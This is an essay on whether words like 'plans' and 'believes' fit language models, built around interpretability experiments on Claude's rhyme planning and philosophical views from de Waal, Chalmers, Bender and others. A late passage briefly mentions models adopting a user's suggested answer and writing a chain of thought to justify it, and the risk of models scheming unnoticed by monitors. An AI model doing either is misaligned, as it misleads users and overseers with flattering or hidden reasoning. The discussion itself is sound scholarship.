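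Another reply is that scientists became too skeptical of ape language after the Nim study. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results. In 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that a bonobo named Kanzi had responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual, compared with 66% for a two-year-old child. Critics dispute how much grammar this required, but Nim's failure to produce sentences didn't show that no ape could understand them.

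### A team that expected the opposite result

According to Anthropic's public summary, the researchers set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes, but found that it did. If this is right, they didn't simply see what they expected, which is a partial defence against the charge of bias.

Terrace's change of mind was convincing partly because he had hoped for the opposite result. The couplet team expected to find no planning, but they may not have wanted that result, since "Claude plans its rhymes" makes a more exciting paper than "Claude improvises". After the surprise, the team also had plenty of room for judgement in choosing labels, grouping features and selecting poems to publish. Excitement about the finding could have biased these choices towards planning, even though the team's original expectation could not have.

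The remark also doesn't answer McDermott's complaint about assuming that a name is accurate. The team asked whether Claude planned or improvised, both words for things poets do. If Claude does something no poet does, choosing between these words would hide it. Outside researchers who use other methods and definitions are a better check, and their results have been mixed.

### Refusing the words

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists who worried about anthropomorphism often made the opposite mistake, which he called "anthropodenial", the refusal to recognise human-like characteristics in animals that may have them. He objected to neutral-sounding terms such as "mouth-to-mouth contact" for what looks like a kiss between two chimpanzees. He argued that if closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar processes are responsible.

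De Waal's own research shows how a human word can help. In the 1970s he noticed that chimpanzees often kissed or embraced soon after a fight, and he called this reconciliation. The word implied that former opponents should seek each other out more after a fight than at other times, and he and a colleague confirmed this by counting. The term "mouth-to-mouth contact" would not have suggested that prediction. Similarly, the word "plan" gives researchers a reason to intervene at a line break, several words before the rhyme.

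De Waal's argument from kinship doesn't apply to language models, which share no recent ancestor with us. A model may write like a person because it learned from human writing, and it could do so by a very different process. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from inside a model than he demanded from chimpanzees, but not to reject that evidence if researchers find it.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of being unfair to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. Animal researchers have made this mistake too. Elephants seemed unable to use a stick to reach food, but an elephant can't smell or feel properly with its trunk while holding a stick. In 2011, Foerder and colleagues reported that Kandula, a young elephant who wouldn't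 use sticks, rolled a large cube under some fruit and stood on the cube to reach the fruit.

Language models can fail for similarly irrelevant reasons. An early comparison suggested that people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received training. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people. Models also failed at the Tower of Hanoi when they ran out of space to write out the moves. But critics can't be expected to accept new excuses indefinitely. Defenders who blame an obstacle should predict that the model will succeed once researchers remove it, just as Kandula succeeded when he had a cube.

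The other bias is to accept that a model succeeds but deny that it has the ability, simply because it works differently from a person. A method can be unlike ours and still be general and reliable, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Claude isn't really adding 36 and 59 just because it doesn't carry a 1. A better objection would be to find sums on which the method fails. Critics need more than an unfamiliar mechanism to show that models don't plan or reason, though Millière and Rathkopf's argument doesn't show that they do.

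## Can the findings be stated without these words?

Anyone who distrusts the verb "plans" can try to report the couplet experiments without it. The poem about the silver moon is a good test case. Lindsey and colleagues added their "green" feature at the line break, which changed Claude's second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

### One result in three versions

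The first version mentions only activations and probabilities. In simplified form, let h be the list of activations at the line break, g another list of the same length, and c a number that sets how strongly the researchers add g. Then

P(line ends in "green" | h + c × g) > P(line ends in "green" | h)

and adding g also changes the probabilities of the words before the last one. The team estimated probabilities like these for the carrot couplet by having Claude write the line 500 times in each experiment.

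The functional version is that at the line break, Claude represents the next line's last word, and this representation controls the last word and influences the words before it. The third version is that Claude plans the last word before it writes the line. Anthropic uses the verb "plan" in its public post, under the heading "Does Claude plan its rhymes?"

The versions lead us to expect different results from an experiment that none of the couplet studies included. The researchers would add g at the line break, let Claude write "Upon the meadow's", then restore the original activations at the line break and let Claude finish the line.

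| Version | Expected result | What it leaves out | What a reader may wrongly add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and probabilities | None, until someone runs the network | That g has anything to do with the word "green" | That finding g required no interpretation |
| Functional | The line turns back towards "night" | Whether Claude compared "night" with other endings | That Claude does this in every poem |
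| "Plans" | The same, and perhaps that Claude could say which word it was heading for | The line break, and how often the intervention failed | An aim, and an awareness of having one |

The formula doesn't cover the new experiment, because it describes only additions that stay in place for the whole line. Someone with access to the network could calculate the result, but that would amount to running the experiment.

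The functional version makes a testable prediction. If the representation at the line break controls the ending, Claude might finish with something like "Upon the meadow's quiet night". If it still wrote "green", something else must have determined the ending, perhaps a copy of "green" that Claude had stored at a later position while writing the first three words.

Saying that Claude "plans" leads to the same prediction, but it also suggests others based on what we know about people, and one of these already looks doubtful. A poet planning a rhyme would reject the word "green" if it came to mind and didn't rhyme, but Claude often ended its lines with "green" anyway. After "There once was a bot named Claude", it normally wrote "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" added, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". This doesn't prove that Claude never checks a planned word against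 the rhyme, because the intervention may have been too strong for any check to overcome. But it is a reason to say that Claude planned its last word rather than its rhyme.

### Is a word dispensable if we can paraphrase it?

Two of the versions do without "plans", but a statement doesn't become false because we can paraphrase it. A woman we describe as "the mother of a parent" is still a grandmother. Likewise, if "plans" means what the functional version spells out, and that version is true, then Claude plans. A critic could argue that the verb adds nothing and that scientists should drop it, but this wouldn't show that Claude doesn't plan.

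The version in terms of activations describes particular numbers in one network, so it isn't a paraphrase in this sense. Qwen-3 14B prepares for "an accountant" using different numbers, so the functional version can express what the two models have in common, but a formula for Claude can't.

The same is true of people. Maria decides on Monday to take Friday's train to Boston, and goes to a ticket machine. Suppose a neuroscientist could list every neuron whose firing led her there. The list would account for her movements without the word "plan", but it would leave out that she would have gone to the ticket office if the machine had been broken, and that a colleague with a different brain has the same plan. If the paraphrase argument showed that Claude has no plans, it would also show that Maria has none.

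The argument is stronger against the full reading. If "plans" implies that Claude understands what it is doing, the functional version no longer means the same thing, because it could be true of a model that understood nothing. Dropping the verb then removes a claim that the experiment didn't support.

### Does a lower-level description make a higher-level one false?

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that beliefs, desires and intentions can still be useful in explaining and predicting human behaviour even if it has another explanation. They think the same is true of language models, which counts against another argument, that Claude doesn't really plan because it only multiplies and adds numbers. When a model uses a new name to refer to something, for example, they find this easier to explain by attributing intentions to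 the model than by describing its implementation.

However, a description can be useful without being true, and lower-level descriptions sometimes refute higher-level ones. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the patient's leg kicks, the signal travels from the knee to the spinal cord and straight back to the thigh muscle, without first going through the brain. This refutes the claim that the patient decided to kick, because a decision would have required a process that didn't take place.

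Descriptions of neurons can also support claims about planning. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded rat neurons that normally fire when the animal is at a particular place. Before a rat set off towards a remembered goal, these neurons often fired in a quick sequence that traced a path from the rat's position to the goal. The involvement of neurons would be an odd reason to deny that rats plan. If Maria's brain does something similar, a complete description of her neurons would explain how she plans.

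Whether the word "planning" applies therefore depends on what the lower-level description contains. In Gemma-2-2B, the features for "habit" mattered only just before the word appeared. This counts against planning, much as the path of the nerve signal in a knee-jerk reflex counts against a decision to kick. In Claude, changing the activations at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which counts in favor of planning. Claude does this through arithmetic, so the arithmetic is not a reason to deny that Claude does it.

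### Is a model just repeating patterns from text?

The best-known argument against mental vocabulary concerns meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how often they go together in its training data, without reference to meaning, and they argue that readers supply the meaning themselves.

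Bender and Koller illustrated the idea in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages and begins to answer in place of one islander. This works until the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. On this view, words such as "plans" and "understands" are at best shorthand, and they encourage people to imagine a mind behind the text.

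Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. They cite a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board. Using a probe on the network's activations, researchers could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves. When researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the network still played those games just as well as the others.

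Goldstein and Levinstein add that people also learn from statistical patterns. A more general strategy is to explain away a model's apparent thoughts by describing how they arose. Grzankowski and colleagues think this weakens the case for attributing a mind to the model but doesn't refute it.

Claude's features also seem to track more than the way words combine in one language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages. This makes "parrot" a poor description of the mechanism, though it doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who think that meaning requires a connection to something outside language.

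The dispute about meaning matters less for claims about couplets than for most claims about models. Rhyme depends on the form of words, and both sides agree that models learn form. A system with no information about rabbits could still represent the word "rabbit" and write a line that led to it. Bender and her colleagues could accept the functional reading in this case, though they would probably still object to the word "plans".

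*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words would have meaning only if the model had the right kind of intentions, which it can't plausibly have, but accepts that people can still learn truths from those words. The couplet experiments don't count against this argument, because a state that leads Claude to write "rabbit" is not an intention to communicate.

### Careful use and "quasi" mental states

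In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan advises readers to remember that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the way people write. The answer "Neil Armstrong" doesn't show that the model knows anything about the Moon. Shanahan doesn't mind people saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, because this misleads nobody, but he thinks such talk is riskier when a machine replies in fluent sentences. Ibrahim and Cheng note that he also calls for new metaphors.

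Shanahan's position supports the shorthand reading for a language model on its own. He is more willing to use words such as "believes" for a larger system that can check its statements against the world. He also doesn't want to hold the meanings of old words fixed. In a later essay, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he looks for a conception of consciousness that could fit chatbots without bodies. His Moon example is a good reason not to infer planning from a good couplet, but it describes only a model's inputs and outputs, while the couplet experiments changed something inside the model.

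In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the corresponding belief. This is close to Dennett's test for belief itself, but Chalmers doesn't claim that a quasi-belief is a belief. The term lets engineers ask whether an agent quasi-believes that it has saved a file without first deciding whether the agent has a mind.

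Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes the term too broad. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet it seems different in kind from a language model. Congdon also points out that one prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs. Chalmers thinks enough of a model's behaviour stays consistent for the term to be useful.

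Others think the prefix is unnecessary. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, a co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman defends a version of these "as if" mental states but says they are really mental states.

"Quasi-plans" would be a poor term for the couplet finding, because whether Claude quasi-plans its rhymes depends only on the couplets it writes. The claim would have been true before anyone looked inside Claude, and it would still be true if Claude improvised every rhyme but wrote good couplets. Quasi-interpretation is therefore a more precise version of the shorthand reading.

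Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to understand it. For example, activity in the concepts "kill" and "humans" fits both the thought of killing people and the thought of sparing them. Even once we know which thought it is, we still need to know whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition.

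By this standard, the couplet experiments directly identified only concepts. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features seem to represent a word such as "accountant" in general, not only when the model is planning to write it. Researchers infer that "rabbit" is a goal, based on where its feature is active and what the feature does.

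Claude's internal representation of "rabbit" could be an expectation rather than an intention. A reader who expects a poet to end a line with "rabbit" may also expect "like a" before it. A language model writes by turning its predictions into text, so an expectation could affect its writing in the same way as an intention. Researchers could test this by asking Claude to guess how a clumsy poet would finish the couplet, and then to finish it well. If "rabbit" were only an expectation about the poet, a better word should replace it when Claude tries to finish the couplet well.

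Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" have many human associations, and suggests "models" and "goals" as alternatives. He expects researchers to develop more general categories that would also cover a thermostat, which can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim at 70. His view supports the functional reading, as long as researchers identify the goal as well as the concept.

### From representations to beliefs and intentions

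Goldstein and Levinstein also support the functional reading, but only for representations. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by the main philosophical theories of representation, such as having internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models do. Beliefs and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence that models have these is inconclusive.

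Coding agents, which can write a plan and revise it, are the best evidence in favour. But a user sets the agent's goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. Developers can add a memory, but a more serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent in one conversation might want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation.

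An internal state that controls a rhyme may meet the conditions for a representation without being an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein think philosophers who care about internal states will find this easier to settle than those who rely on behaviour, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, and understand what they are doing. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of the network. They argue that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and acting implies intention. They reject the inference that a system can't have a mind because it is "just" a computer program, and they point out that people also make mistakes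 in planning and reasoning. They accept the full reading of these words, except that they leave consciousness aside.

Critics can object to the first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument, which is that ChatGPT literally answers questions. A departure board also "answers" the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody thinks it knows. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will probably also doubt that it literally answers questions.

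Cappelen and Dever's argument is also too general to explain the couplet findings. If acting implies intention, Gemma-2-2B intended to write its line about "a crunchy habit" just as Claude intended to write about a rabbit. They could rightly reply that a person can intend to write a couplet and still improvise the rhyme, but then researchers still need to look inside a model to find out whether it planned the rhyme.

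### What can writers do?

Writers who want to keep the verb can define it. Hanna and Ameisen define "latent planning" because they worry about applying the label too broadly, and other teams can test a model against the conditions in their definition. But the four definitions compared earlier give different results for the same sentences, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses. News reports also tend to use the word without the definition, and their readers give it its ordinary meaning.

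The qualifiers in "latent planning" and "implicit planning" indicate where the planning happens, not how much it resembles ordinary planning. Maar and colleagues also apply "implicit planning" to models that adopt an answer suggested by the user and then write a chain of thought to justify it. They reason that the model must be "entertaining" the answer before it writes the justification. Justifying a suggested answer is very different from writing a line that leads to its rhyme. "Latent" can also make planning sound secretive. Hanna and Ameisen mention the danger that models could scheme without alerting the people who monitor them, but their own experiments use sentences about accountants and dogs and don't test for scheming.

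Putting the words in quotation marks is easier than replacing them, but readers may not know what the marks mean. Lindsey and colleagues put them around "in its head" and "metacognitive", but not around "forward planning". A note defines "in its head", so the marks there introduce a technical term. Without a note, readers could just as easily take them as a sign of doubt. The marks are also lost when someone reads the sentence aloud.

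New technical words avoid some misleading associations, but people have to learn them. Congdon suggests saying that a model can "predict" and "steer" instead of "believe" and "desire". That change would make it harder to connect research on models with what psychologists already know about planning. Familiar words also keep their old associations when they are given new uses. "Hallucination" has become a standard term for a confident false answer, though it suggests that the model perceives something that isn't there. Chalmers uses "quasi-" to leave open whether a model really has beliefs, but "it only quasi-believes that" sounds like a denial.

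A writer could define "plan" and state the main limits of the evidence before using the word: "In about half of the poems studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a possible last word before it wrote the line. In the cases tested, changing that representation usually changed the line. We call this planning." That is far too long for a headline. "Claude prepares some of its rhymes in advance" would fit and claim less than "Claude plans", although "prepares" also describes something people do.
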